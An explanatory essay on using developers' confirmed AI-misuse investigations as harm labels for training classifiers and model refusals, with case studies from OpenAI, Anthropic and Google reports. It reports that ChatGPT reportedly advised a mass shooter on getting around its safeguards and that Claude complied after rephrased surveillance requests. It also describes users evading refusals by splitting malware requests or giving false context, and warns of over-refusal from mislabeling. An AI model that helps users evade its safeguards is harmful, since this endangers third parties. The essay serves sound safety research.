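# Confirmed misuse cases as harm labels for training AI models

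## How AI developers investigate misuse, and the labels this could yield

A confirmed misuse case is an instance of AI misuse that the model's developer has investigated and judged real, such as a fraud ring, a hacking campaign or a covert propaganda outlet. The developer usually bans the accounts involved and publishes some of the cases. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all do this.

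Developers could also use these findings to label examples for training AI models to judge whether a request is harmful. Trustworthy labels for this are scarce. An investigator who has traced an operation from its prompts to a network of fake news sites seems to know something that no one could have learned from a single prompt. Still, it is not obvious that such findings are reliable enough to treat as true labels of harm.

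### The work of a threat-intelligence team

In computer security, "threat intelligence" is the study of who is attacking, how, and why. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides this work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

Anthropic says it detects misuse through its own detection tools, its enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and public sources. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) adds that staff compare signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, with typical usage, and that they monitor social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. In March 2025, Anthropic described the programme as a "safety net" for harms that its routine detection misses. Its investigators search large volumes of conversations with Clio, which groups conversations by topic, and with hierarchical summarization,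 which summarizes single interactions and then examines the summaries together for problems at the account level. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp and ended with bans on a network of accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that ran romance, investment and gambling scams.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that shows what the investigators do next. An account was using Claude to write and rewrite political articles for about 70 websites, each made to look like an independent local newsroom. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The investigators used shared hosting to tie all the sites to a single operator account, and also linked the sites to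 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters. They thus confirmed an operation, meaning the whole activity of one actor or group, which may span many accounts, conversations and AI products.

Attributions vary in completeness and confidence. Anthropic traced the fake newsrooms to LKM Company, an advertising agency based in France, but could not establish which clients had commissioned the articles. In another case, someone used Claude to try to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Anthropic assessed "with low confidence" that this user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

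Developers then ban the accounts involved, which cuts off access but may not stop the activity. A consultant used Claude to engineer a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform ran on local AI models, so the ban did not affect it. Another user ran a service that gave virologists in blocked regions covert access to Claude, and was back within days of being banned.

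In the last two steps, Anthropic uses its findings to change its classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and shares what it has learned with governments, industry partners and the public.

All three companies now publish regularly. OpenAI began in February 2024 and had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, when it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It has since added shorter reports on single operations, such as *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group published its first survey of Gemini misuse in January 2025 and has followed it with a running series. The latest edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came out on November 16, 2026. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The September report covers seven kinds of harm, from cyber operations to weapons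 development. In it, Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" because it chose the most notable and novel ones.

### Labels, classifiers and behaviour training

A label is the answer attached to a training example. For a system that screens requests, the example might be a conversation, labeled either "misuse" or "benign". A misuse classifier is a model, separate from the one that talks to the user, that scores requests, conversations or whole accounts for likely misuse.

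Training a classifier means adjusting its internal numbers until its scores sit close to the labels. Engineers measure closeness with a loss function. In the commonest one, cross-entropy, the label *y* is 1 for misuse and 0 for benign, the score *s* lies between 0 and 1, and

loss = −[*y* ln *s* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *s*)].

For an example labelled as misuse, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.30, so training pushes the score up.

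Suppose that 100 requests give the classifier identical input, and 20 of them are labeled "misuse". The classifier has to give all 100 the same score, *s*. The total loss, −20 ln *s* − 80 ln(1 − *s*), is smallest at *s* = 0.20, the share of those requests that carry the label. In general, a well-trained classifier's score estimates how often inputs like the current one are labeled "misuse". If the labels record whether a reviewer disapproved of a request, the score predicts the reviewer's disapproval. More data of the same kind makes that prediction more accurate, but the score still predicts disapproval.

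Anthropic runs many classifiers simultaneously during conversations, each designed to detect one kind of harm. When a classifier flags a conversation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Staff may also investigate patterns of violations and warn the account holder or close the account. Some of these classifiers are Claude models that engineers have fine-tuned (trained further) for the purpose. Others are Claude models prompted with written instructions, so engineers can change them by editing the instructions, without labelled examples.

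Behaviour training changes what the AI model itself does, including which requests it refuses. One common method uses a second model, called a reward model, to score possible answers, and trains the main model to favour answers that score well. If a request is labelled "misuse", a refusal can score higher, and over many examples the main model learns to refuse similar requests. A mistake in this training affects how the model answers all users, while a classifier's mistake affects only whether the conversation it is checking gets blocked.

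### The missing ground truth

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the fact that a label is supposed to record. A bank that trains a model to predict loan defaults has plenty of it, because the bank eventually learns whether each loan was repaid. Most safety labels for AI models are not based on an observed outcome like this. A grader, who may be a person or another AI model, reads a request and perhaps the answer, and judges it against the developer's written usage policy. Anthropic's safety evaluations work roughly this way, with its models grading Claude's responses and human reviewers providing a further check. The grader does not see what the user later does with the answer, so the label records only an opinion about the text.

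This matters because many harmful requests do not look harmful. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website, that could belong to ordinary work or to abuse depending on the context. In one case, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, so the developer asked instead for separate pieces of code to convert a program into another format, to load it into memory and to read a browser's stored credentials. OpenAI judged that the developer probably assembled the pieces into malware elsewhere, but it could not independently verify anything that happened off its platform.

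Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with a Russian procurement manager who was getting around European export controls. Each request (a price quote, a tender document, a supplier search) seemed mundane on its own. Gemini users sometimes gave false context. One China-linked hacker, for example, posed as a player in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking game. The problem is even harder in biology, where Anthropic concluded that no one can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields where the same knowledge can be used for medicine and weapons, so a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

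Developers also see only part of what an actor does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that threat activity is seldom confined to one platform and that some actors use different AI models at different stages of their work. A grader at one company may therefore see only one stage of an operation whose other stages ran on a competitor's system.

Confirmed cases appear to supply the missing event, with details no grader could have learned from one request. Anthropic's investigators found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state-media outlet, that matched, word for word, text Claude had generated. They watched a weapons cell in northern Yemen use Claude to develop guidance software, test-fire a rocket, and return within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, at least one of which was registered with an email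 address that, according to outside reports, had also sent phishing messages.

Some of the evidence comes from outside the developer. Anthropic's own data doesn't show what happens to an influence operation's content once the campaign goes live, so the company uses open-source research, public reporting and data from other platforms to find out. Google also has evidence from its Mandiant unit, which investigates break-ins for the organisations affected. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on this incident-response work and on what Google observes on Gemini.

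A retrospective label is one assigned after the event, based on what came out later. A harm label records that a use of the model contributed to actual harm, rather than that it broke a rule or looked suspicious. Confirmed cases are attractive because they seem to offer labels that are both.

### Findings already feed back into the models

Developers' own statements, most plainly Google's, suggest that they already use findings from misuse investigations to improve their models. In several case studies, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used the findings to strengthen "both classifiers and the model itself", so that Gemini could refuse to help with such attacks in future. These cases include experimental malware that called Gemini to rewrite its own code and an Iranian state-backed group whose members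 pretended to be students. Google (2026) said again in February that it had strengthened its security controls and its Gemini models against misuse.

OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 report that its safety teams use information from disruptions to improve threat modelling and detections, "model policies, and model behavior". At Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, reported that the company had updated its classifiers and expanded its probes in response to what they found. (A probe, in the usual sense of the word, is a small detector that works from a model's internal activity instead of its text.)

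Anthropic's September 2026 report describes Chinese police and state-security users who had Claude help them monitor dissidents. In one case, Claude refused, but the user rephrased the request and got the material. In another, Claude complied across many sessions. Anthropic wrote that it was incorporating these findings into new safeguards "and into our model training".

None of these statements describes a training procedure. A description would include which of an operation's requests became training examples, how each was labeled, what traffic represented benign use, and how answers to legitimate users changed afterwards. *Building safeguards for Claude* comes closest. Anthropic explains there that when its evaluation and detection processes flag a problem, the safeguards team can work with the training teams on remedies such as updating the reward models, or can adjust the system prompt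 (the standing instructions a deployed model receives before each conversation). That passage covers potentially harmful outputs in general and doesn't discuss confirmed cases separately.

Because of this gap, the same words could describe very different practices. To "strengthen a classifier" with a case, engineers might write a rule that matches the operation's known websites, or add a new trick to a prompted classifier's instructions. They might also train the classifier on artificial requests that imitate the case, or label the actor's real conversations "misuse" and retrain on those. Only the last method uses confirmed cases as labels in the strict sense. Google's phrase "the model itself" and Anthropic's "model training" indicate some kind of behaviour training, but not whether it used the real conversations.

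### The argument for training on confirmed cases

The case for using these findings as harm labels is simple, and as far as the published statements go, no developer has spelled it out. Laid out in steps, it needs five premises:

1. The confirmation is correct: the investigators judged a real case of misuse to be one.
2. What they confirmed is harm, and not merely a broken rule or a bad intention.
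3. The finding applies to the individual requests in the case, and not only to the operation as a whole.
4. Traffic that no investigation has confirmed as misuse is benign.
5. Confirmed cases resemble the misuse that matters most to prevent.

Therefore, training on confirmed cases gives a classifier, or the model itself, correct beliefs about harmful use.

The arithmetic of the classifier shows why the argument needs all five. Let *L* = 1 for a request that belongs to a confirmed case and *L* = 0 for every other request. Let *H* = 1 for a request that contributed to harm and *H* = 0 otherwise. Developers can observe *L* but want to know *H*. If the confirmations are correct, establish harm, and hold for each request in the case, then every request with *L* = 1 also has *H* = 1. If unconfirmed traffic is benign, every request with *L* = 0 has *H* = 0. *L* and *H* then agree on all traffic,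 so a classifier trained on *L* is in effect trained on *H*. Where 20 of 100 indistinguishable requests belong to confirmed cases, the score settles at 0.20, which is also the true share of harmful requests among them.

This result covers only the traffic in the training data. A developer also wants the classifier to work on next year's traffic and on the rare operations that could do the most damage, and the fifth premise, about resemblance, extends the result to both. Behaviour training relies on the same premises, since *L* and *H* must agree for a model that learns to refuse where *L* = 1 to learn where its help does harm.

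If one of the first four premises is false, the loss still falls during training. The score still settles at the share of requests that are confirmed, but that share no longer equals the share that are harmful. Developers can't detect the difference from the training process because *H* appears nowhere in the data.

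## What a confirmed case confirms: breach, intent, contribution or harm

Since ordinary training data contain no record of harm, investigators would have to supply one. But when they call a case "confirmed misuse", they may be making any of four claims:

- Breach: the user broke one of the developer's rules.
- Intent: the user meant to do harm.
- Contribution: the user's operation made use of what the model produced.
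- Harm: someone ended up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

A case can confirm breach, intent, contribution or harm without confirming the others. A student who hides their location to use ChatGPT for homework in a country where OpenAI offers no service commits only a breach. PROMPTFLUX, the experimental malware that Google found calling Gemini to rewrite its own code, showed intent but caused no known harm. A harm label requires both harm and a contribution from the model, but not intent, since a careless user can also do damage with a model's help.

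### What a developer can see

Breach is the easiest claim to establish, because the developer wrote the rule and holds the records. Sometimes it takes hardly any judgement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports the company sent to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of them, software had matched a file's digital fingerprint to that of known abuse material, which establishes what the file is regardless of the user's intent.

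Investigators have to infer intent from what users write and upload, and some users are frank about it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China. Users in one cluster posed as Americans and complained online that data centres were raising their electricity bills. They also uploaded a document on how to influence opinion and keep fake accounts running on platforms that try to detect them. The other cluster attacked US tariffs and technology policy, and one of its users called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments.

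This is good evidence that the operators meant to deceive people about who was writing the comments. It is less clear whether they meant to harm anyone, since the comments about electricity prices drew on real news stories and joined a debate that Americans were already having.

To establish contribution, investigators look for places where the model's output was used. OpenAI found comments and images from both clusters on X. Output is harder to trace when operators rework it or pass it through other tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that ran fake news outlets aimed at Africa and the UK. Its staff had ChatGPT write a video script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces and turn each piece into a prompt for a video generator. ChatGPT then translated the script into French. The French caption in one finished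 video contained a spelling mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI inferred that someone had transcribed the caption from the audio without a French speaker checking it. OpenAI could match the video's images to the prompts ChatGPT had written but could not confirm which service had generated the images.

Some parts of a confirmed operation involve no contribution from the model. OpenAI used reposts and timing to link the tariff campaign to a set of X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. ChatGPT also refused when the other cluster asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident.

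Misuse harms other people, mostly where the developer cannot observe it. A fraud victim's loss appears in a bank's records, and a voter's change of mind may not be recorded anywhere. Even with access to all the relevant records, a developer would also need to know what would have happened without the misuse to confirm that it caused harm.

### Worse off than otherwise

The standard philosophical account of harm compares two courses of events. An event harms a person if that person is worse off than they would have been had the event not occurred. Let *w*₁ stand for how well off the person is after the event, and *w*₀ for how well off they would have been without it. Then

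harm = *w*₀ − *w*₁.

If a swindler takes $10,000 that a retiree would otherwise have kept, the harm is $10,000.

The account has a well-known difficulty with backup causes. Suppose two people have each decided to poison the same man. One gets there first, and he dies at noon. Had she held back, the other would have killed him at five past. By the formula, she deprived him of only five minutes of life, which seems a bizarre way to describe a murder. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because the actual cause takes effect before another that would have produced the same result.

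Misuse of AI is full of backups. Imagine a swindler who writes messages with one company's model and takes a sum *h* from a victim. Had that model refused, the swindler would have turned to a rival model with probability *q* and taken the same sum. On average, the help made a difference of

*h* − *qh* = (1 − *q*)*h*.

With *h* = $10,000 and *q* = 0.9, the difference is $1,000. If the swindler was certain to find a substitute, the difference is zero, even though the victim still lost $10,000. The rival company could say the same if the swindler had used its model first. Each developer could truthfully report that its help changed nothing, and neither company's harm labels would include the victim's loss.

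One option is to compare the actual events with a world in which neither model helps. The two companies together then account for the full $10,000, though the formula doesn't settle how to divide it. Another option is to drop the comparison and ask only whether the model's output played a part in the events. The swindler's model meets that test, but so does a model that corrected a comma in one message.

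A developer deciding whether a model should refuse has good reason to care about *q*, because a refusal protects the victim only if it changes what happens next. But *q* depends on the market for AI models and shifts whenever somebody releases a new one, so a label that includes it can become wrong without any new discovery about the case. New releases do not change the history of who used which output. It therefore seems better for a label to record contribution and for the developer to estimate separately the difference a refusal would make.

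Developers sometimes make claims about how much difference their models made. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reports in its subtitle "no significant audience increase due to our services". That claim depends on how large the audience would have been without ChatGPT, which nobody observed. It is easiest to defend when the audience is tiny, because the model cannot have added more people than the total audience.

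Bans provide a little evidence about what operators would have done without the model, because they show what operators do when they lose access. OpenAI first disrupted Stop News in 2024. By the following year the operation was using ChatGPT again, mostly for text and with far fewer images. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, also noted a steep fall in the operation's AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it. The operators may have given up images because they had trouble making them elsewhere, or because the reports had made their style easy to recognise. In either case the operation continued, which suggests that the images were never essential to it.

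### Measuring spread in place of harm

The problem is especially hard for influence operations, because they act on opinion. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, gave several reasons why an investigator cannot measure an operation's effects while it is running. Outsiders seldom know what the operators wanted to achieve. Many other things affect opinion on a war or an election at the same time. Investigators also tend to find an operation after it has begun, and they work from partial data. So Nimmo proposed measuring how far a message travels from where the operators planted it. A "breakout" happens when people outside the operation carry the message to a new audience.

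| Category | What investigators observe | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the community where the message started | 15,000 tweets about Polish protesters in 2017, over within hours |
| Two | Spread on one platform, or activity on several without spread | A pro-Beijing network on three platforms whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
| Three | Several platforms, with spread on more than one | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
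| Four | Mainstream media report or repeat the message | A false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations, briefly carried by Reuters |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | Donald Trump's 2016 claim that Google was suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the message calls for violence | The leak of hacked Democratic Party emails, after which senior officials resigned |

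Two investigators can check each other's rating of how far a message spread, which is an advantage over guessing whether it changed minds. But Nimmo said explicitly that spread is not the same as impact. For instance, a politician may repeat a planted message in a debate, and the other participants may reject it.

The top category also includes operations that could have caused harm but didn't. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still placed the operation in Category Six, because an investigator who had discovered the plan beforehand would have needed to treat it as urgent. Later analysts may lower such a rating once they know the outcome, according to a note in the paper. Rating cases by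 their potential danger is sensible for someone deciding which case to work on next, but an engineer who used the categories as harm scores would give the Houston rallies the highest score even though nobody was hurt.

The scale can also miss serious harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral and has limits for operations that do not. For example, Anthropic reported an attempt to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Such an attempt could put lives at risk by succeeding with one person, even if nobody shared any of its content.

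#### The Chinese campaigns of June 2026

In its June 2026 report, OpenAI rated the activity Category One, meaning that it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of breakout. Most of the posts got little or no response. The rating appears at the end of the chapter on the tariff campaign, where the evidence is from X, so it is unclear whether it also covers the campaign on electricity prices. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), which republishes the electricity chapter as a separate case study, reports that the operators posted on multiple platforms. Under Nimmo's definitions, posting on multiple platforms would put the electricity campaign in Category Two.

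The difference would matter to someone turning ratings into labels, because they would need to know which accounts and posts each rating described. It hardly affects whether to worry, since neither campaign found much of a real audience. Of the four claims, OpenAI had strong evidence here for breach and contribution, good evidence for an intent to deceive, and no evidence for harm.

#### The Russian operation of October 2026

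Four months later the pattern was nearly the reverse. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers an Iranian operation and a Russian one called "Dark Clark". The Russian operators ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, whose staff in Latin America interviewed experts and wrote reports. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the evidence suggested that the staff did not know whom they were working for. An unwitting employee who asked an AI model to tidy up an interview would have contributed to the operation without bad intent.

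OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, the highest rating it has given any operation it has disrupted. The best-documented episode began in Peru. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place, the story reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

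Much of what OpenAI knew about such episodes came from reports that the operators had ChatGPT write for their superiors. These reports are poor evidence of harm because the operators had good reason to exaggerate. CNA reports that they also asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". In their internal reports, the Iranian operators used a misleading calculation that made their social media posts look more successful.

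OpenAI therefore looked for confirmation elsewhere. According to Glavcom's Ukrainian news report *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, the operators claimed to have persuaded schools in Ecuador to hold ceremonies swearing loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the military contractor Blackwater. OpenAI found local news stories that fitted the claim and a denial from the education ministry, but could not corroborate everything the operators described.

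The outside evidence supports a high rating for spread but establishes little about ChatGPT. The operators used ChatGPT mostly for internal reporting. They also used it to create forged documents and scripts for fake audio recordings, some of which circulated online, but these were a minority of their requests. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's judgement that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". This strongly suggests that much of Dark Clark would have gone ahead without the model.

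Dark Clark would rank far above the Chinese campaigns by spread, but might well rank below them by the share of public content that came from ChatGPT. A single harm score could only reflect one of these rankings or blend the two. Even one operation may need more than one score. OpenAI rated the Iranian operation's articles, nearly 100 of which appeared in real outlets, as Category Four and its social media comments as Category Two.

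#### How OpenAI revised the Stop News rating

In October 2024, OpenAI rated Stop News Category Three, largely because the operation appeared to have "information partnerships" with websites in the UK. Such partnerships would have meant that independent publishers were carrying its material. VIGINUM and open-source researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the sites to add content without the administrators' knowledge.

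OpenAI reported this in October 2025 and wrote that, on this basis, it "would currently assess" the operation as Category Two, meaning activity on several platforms without significant breakout. Newer figures supported that assessment. The operation's main X account for Africa had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. One video reached 63,300 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that people had shared the videos further or that the media had picked them up.

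The rating fell because outsiders learned something new about websites that OpenAI did not run, although what the operators had typed into ChatGPT in 2024 was unchanged. The discovery weakened the case that Stop News had reached a real audience, left the claims of breach and contribution as they were, and added tampering with other people's websites to the operators' known wrongdoing. A label of only "confirmed misuse" would not have reflected any of these changes.

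### Eleven million bans

Several organisations spent months on Stop News, but most bans get no comparable attention. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Investigators tied a set of fake newsrooms to a French advertising agency, but they cannot trace which websites 11.4 million accounts served or who paid for them.

The grounds for these bans are also much broader than misuse in the everyday sense. Anthropic bans accounts for violating its usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms of service, or its rules on supported regions. A ban for logging in from an unsupported country may be correct but has no bearing on whether the user intended harm. Anthropic does not break down the total by reason, so the share of bans for dangerous or abusive use is unknown.

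Appeals do not show how often bans were mistaken, because few banned users appealed. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, about one for every 29 bans, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of appeals and 0.37% of bans. The total number of mistaken bans would be about 1.2 million if users who did not appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, but only 42,000 if everyone who did not appeal deserved the ban.

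Neither assumption is plausible, because users decide for themselves whether to appeal. People with an honest explanation have more reason to appeal, so mistaken bans make up a larger share of appeals than of all bans. Someone running thousands of throwaway accounts will probably open new ones instead of appealing. But some people with a good case give up or never learn that they can appeal, so the 42,000 may well leave out many mistakes. Reviewers can also uphold mistaken bans or overturn correct ones.

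To measure the error rate, Anthropic could have investigators examine a random sample of banned accounts, whether or not the users complained. This would show how often the accounts had broken a rule, but not how often they had caused harm. Ban records are labels for breach, and an engineer who used them as harm labels would train a classifier to treat VPN use, among other things, as dangerous.

### When the outside world confirms the harm

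In some cases, only the harm is certain. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the shooter's mother and younger brother, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. About 25 others were injured, and the shooter died by suicide.

In June 2025, OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account linked to the shooter. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the account was detected by systems that scan for misuse, including use that furthers violence. The flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. OpenAI confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) that its staff considered telling the police and decided against it.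 The company referred users to the police only when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and 1News (2026) reports that it had not identified credible or imminent planning. After the ban, the shooter kept using ChatGPT through other accounts.

In June 2025, OpenAI confirmed a breach and looked for evidence of a planned attack, but did not find enough. The shooting eight months later established harm and intent at that time, but it could not show what the shooter had intended in June.

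It also left contribution open, a question now before the courts. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. On December 3, 2026, a US federal judge ordered the release of the chat logs. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes the few redactions she allowed, which include conversations with "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. Mother Jones magazine reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its own safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. The logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but further evidence about what the shooter did with its answers would be needed to show that they played a part in the attack. It would take still more evidence to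 show that the attack would not have happened without them.

The news story *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* quotes a company representative as writing that OpenAI would refer the account to the police "if it were discovered today". This change of position might reflect a better reading of the old conversations or a lower threshold for referral. Each would call for a different correction to a training set, because a better reading would change what engineers believed about this account, while a lower threshold would change how they treated every account like it.

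Labelling the June 2025 conversations by the massacre that followed them would not show how often similar conversations are followed by violence, which is needed to judge risk. These conversations are famous because of the massacre. Other people may have written much the same things and hurt nobody, but no reporter has looked for them.

### A label with grades

A training label could record these distinctions instead of collapsing them into a yes or no. For each claim, it would state what investigators found, how confident they were, when they reached that view and on what evidence. A label for Stop News might look like this, with confidence levels that are only illustrative:

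| Claim | Finding | Confidence | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Covert influence operation using ChatGPT | High | October 2024, again October 2025 | OpenAI's investigations |
| Intent | Deception for pay, probably by a marketing company; wish to harm unclear | Medium | October 2025 | The operators' prompts, which also included commercial advertising |
| Contribution | ChatGPT's scripts appeared in videos on YouTube and TikTok | High | October 2025 | OpenAI's match of scripts to videos |
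| Spread | Category Three | Withdrawn | October 2024 | Apparent partnerships with UK websites |
| Spread | Category Two | Fairly high | October 2025 | VIGINUM, open-source researchers and audience figures |
| Harm | None established | Low confidence either way | October 2025 | No direct evidence |

Spread has its own rows because it is evidence about harm rather than harm itself. The withdrawn rating stays in the table so engineers can find any model trained on it.

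Such a label can go straight into the loss function for classifiers. Cross-entropy works just as well when the label *y* is a probability between 0 and 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the score *s* is

−*y*/*s* + (1 − *y*)/(1 − *s*),

which is zero exactly when *s* = *y*. A classifier with a separate score for each claim would therefore learn to match the investigators' confidence in each.

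Suppose that in October 2024 investigators put the probability that Stop News reached a real audience through independent websites at 0.7, then lowered it to 0.1 a year later. A classifier that still gave a score of 0.7 would have a loss of about 1.12 on this example. At a score of 0.1 the loss would be about 0.33, so retraining would lower the score. The revision would give no reason to change the scores for breach and contribution.

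Labeling a case "confirmed" without a grade can also overstate the probability of harm. A harm label requires both contribution and harm, so its probability is the probability of contribution multiplied by the probability that harm followed, given the contribution. If investigators were 95% sure that ChatGPT's output had played a part in Stop News, and thought it 10% likely that anyone ended up worse off as a result, the harm label would be 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.1, whereas a yes-or-no system would have recorded 1.

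These probabilities would still be opinions, but a developer could test them. Of the findings that investigators marked 0.7, about 70% should survive later scrutiny. If only 40% did, the developer would know that its investigators were overconfident and could lower their figures before training on them. The test requires someone to re-examine old cases, as VIGINUM did with Stop News.

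## Ordinary requests from confirmed malicious actors, and the risk of over-refusal

A graded label can record how sure investigators were about a case, but engineers still have to decide what to attach it to. Investigators judge a whole operation, while a misuse classifier often scores a single conversation and a model answers or refuses one request at a time. The easiest approach is to label every request in a confirmed operation "misuse". This is safe only if the third premise of the argument for training on confirmed cases is true, which is that the finding applies to each request in the case.

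Much of what malicious actors type is ordinary office work, so it is doubtful that all their requests should be labelled as misuse. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Threat actors use us to be efficient, not make new tools* describes a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, whose staff used ChatGPT to write material for their frauds and also to organise schedules, assign desks and manage the centre's finances. The operators of Dark Clark used ChatGPT mostly for internal reports. If each request were given the label of the account that sent it, a classifier would be trained on seating plans and internal reports as examples of misuse.

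### Operations, accounts, conversations and requests

A verdict that is true of an operation as a whole may be false of a single account, conversation or request within it.

OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer of Windows malware who hid it in a fake copy of Crosshair-X, a tool that draws an aiming mark on the screen for video-game players. The developer signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses and abandoned each account after one conversation about one small improvement to the code. In one conversation, the developer pasted in code and asked for help with a failing HTTPS request, the ordinary encrypted request a program makes to a website. The developer also made requests that look worse, asking for commands that would make Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, ignore chosen files, and for help with code that sent a Telegram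 message whenever the malware compromised a new victim.

Someone who reads all these conversations together can see that they contribute to malware, but the account with the HTTPS problem, read alone, appears to belong to a programmer with a broken web request.

An account used in an attack can also contain far more than the attacker's requests. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found a French-speaking hacktivist, whom it calls GTG-50029, attacking European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched publicly accessible software packages for exposed API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. A second component rotated the attack's requests among the working keys, which mixed them with the traffic of the keys' legitimate owners. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of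 the 42 targets. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one target, including some that listed people's political opinions.

Suppose a company sends 9,500 requests through its API key in a day and an intruder using the stolen key sends 500. If engineers label all of them "misuse", 95% of the labels are wrong, and every wrong label is on a request from the victim of the theft. Anthropic says criminals want stolen keys partly because they provide "cover", since the activity appears to come from the owner.

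The account was therefore too small a unit for ScopeCreep and too large for GTG-50029, so engineers can't solve the problem by always labelling at the same level.

### Learning when only groups have labels

Machine-learning researchers have studied a version of this problem since the 1990s. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997) introduced it with a puzzle in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*. A locksmith has to work out what shape of key opens an office's supply room. Every member of staff has a key to the room, but they hand over whole key chains and won't point out the right key.

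The real task in the paper was to predict whether a molecule smells of musk. A molecule can twist into many shapes, and usually only one or a few of them produce the effect, but the data record only whether the molecule as a whole is active. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) call such a group of items a "bag". If *g* is the true label of an item, the label *f* of a bag follows the rule

*f*(bag) = 1 if *g*(item) = 1 for at least one item in the bag, and 0 otherwise.

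Labeling every request from a confirmed malicious actor as harmful ignores this rule, like assuming that every key on the chain opens the supply room. Dietterich and colleagues found that algorithms that ignored the problem performed very poorly. Their best algorithm started from one shape and grew a region around it until the region included at least one shape of every active molecule and no shape of any inactive one. It predicted 89% of the molecules correctly.

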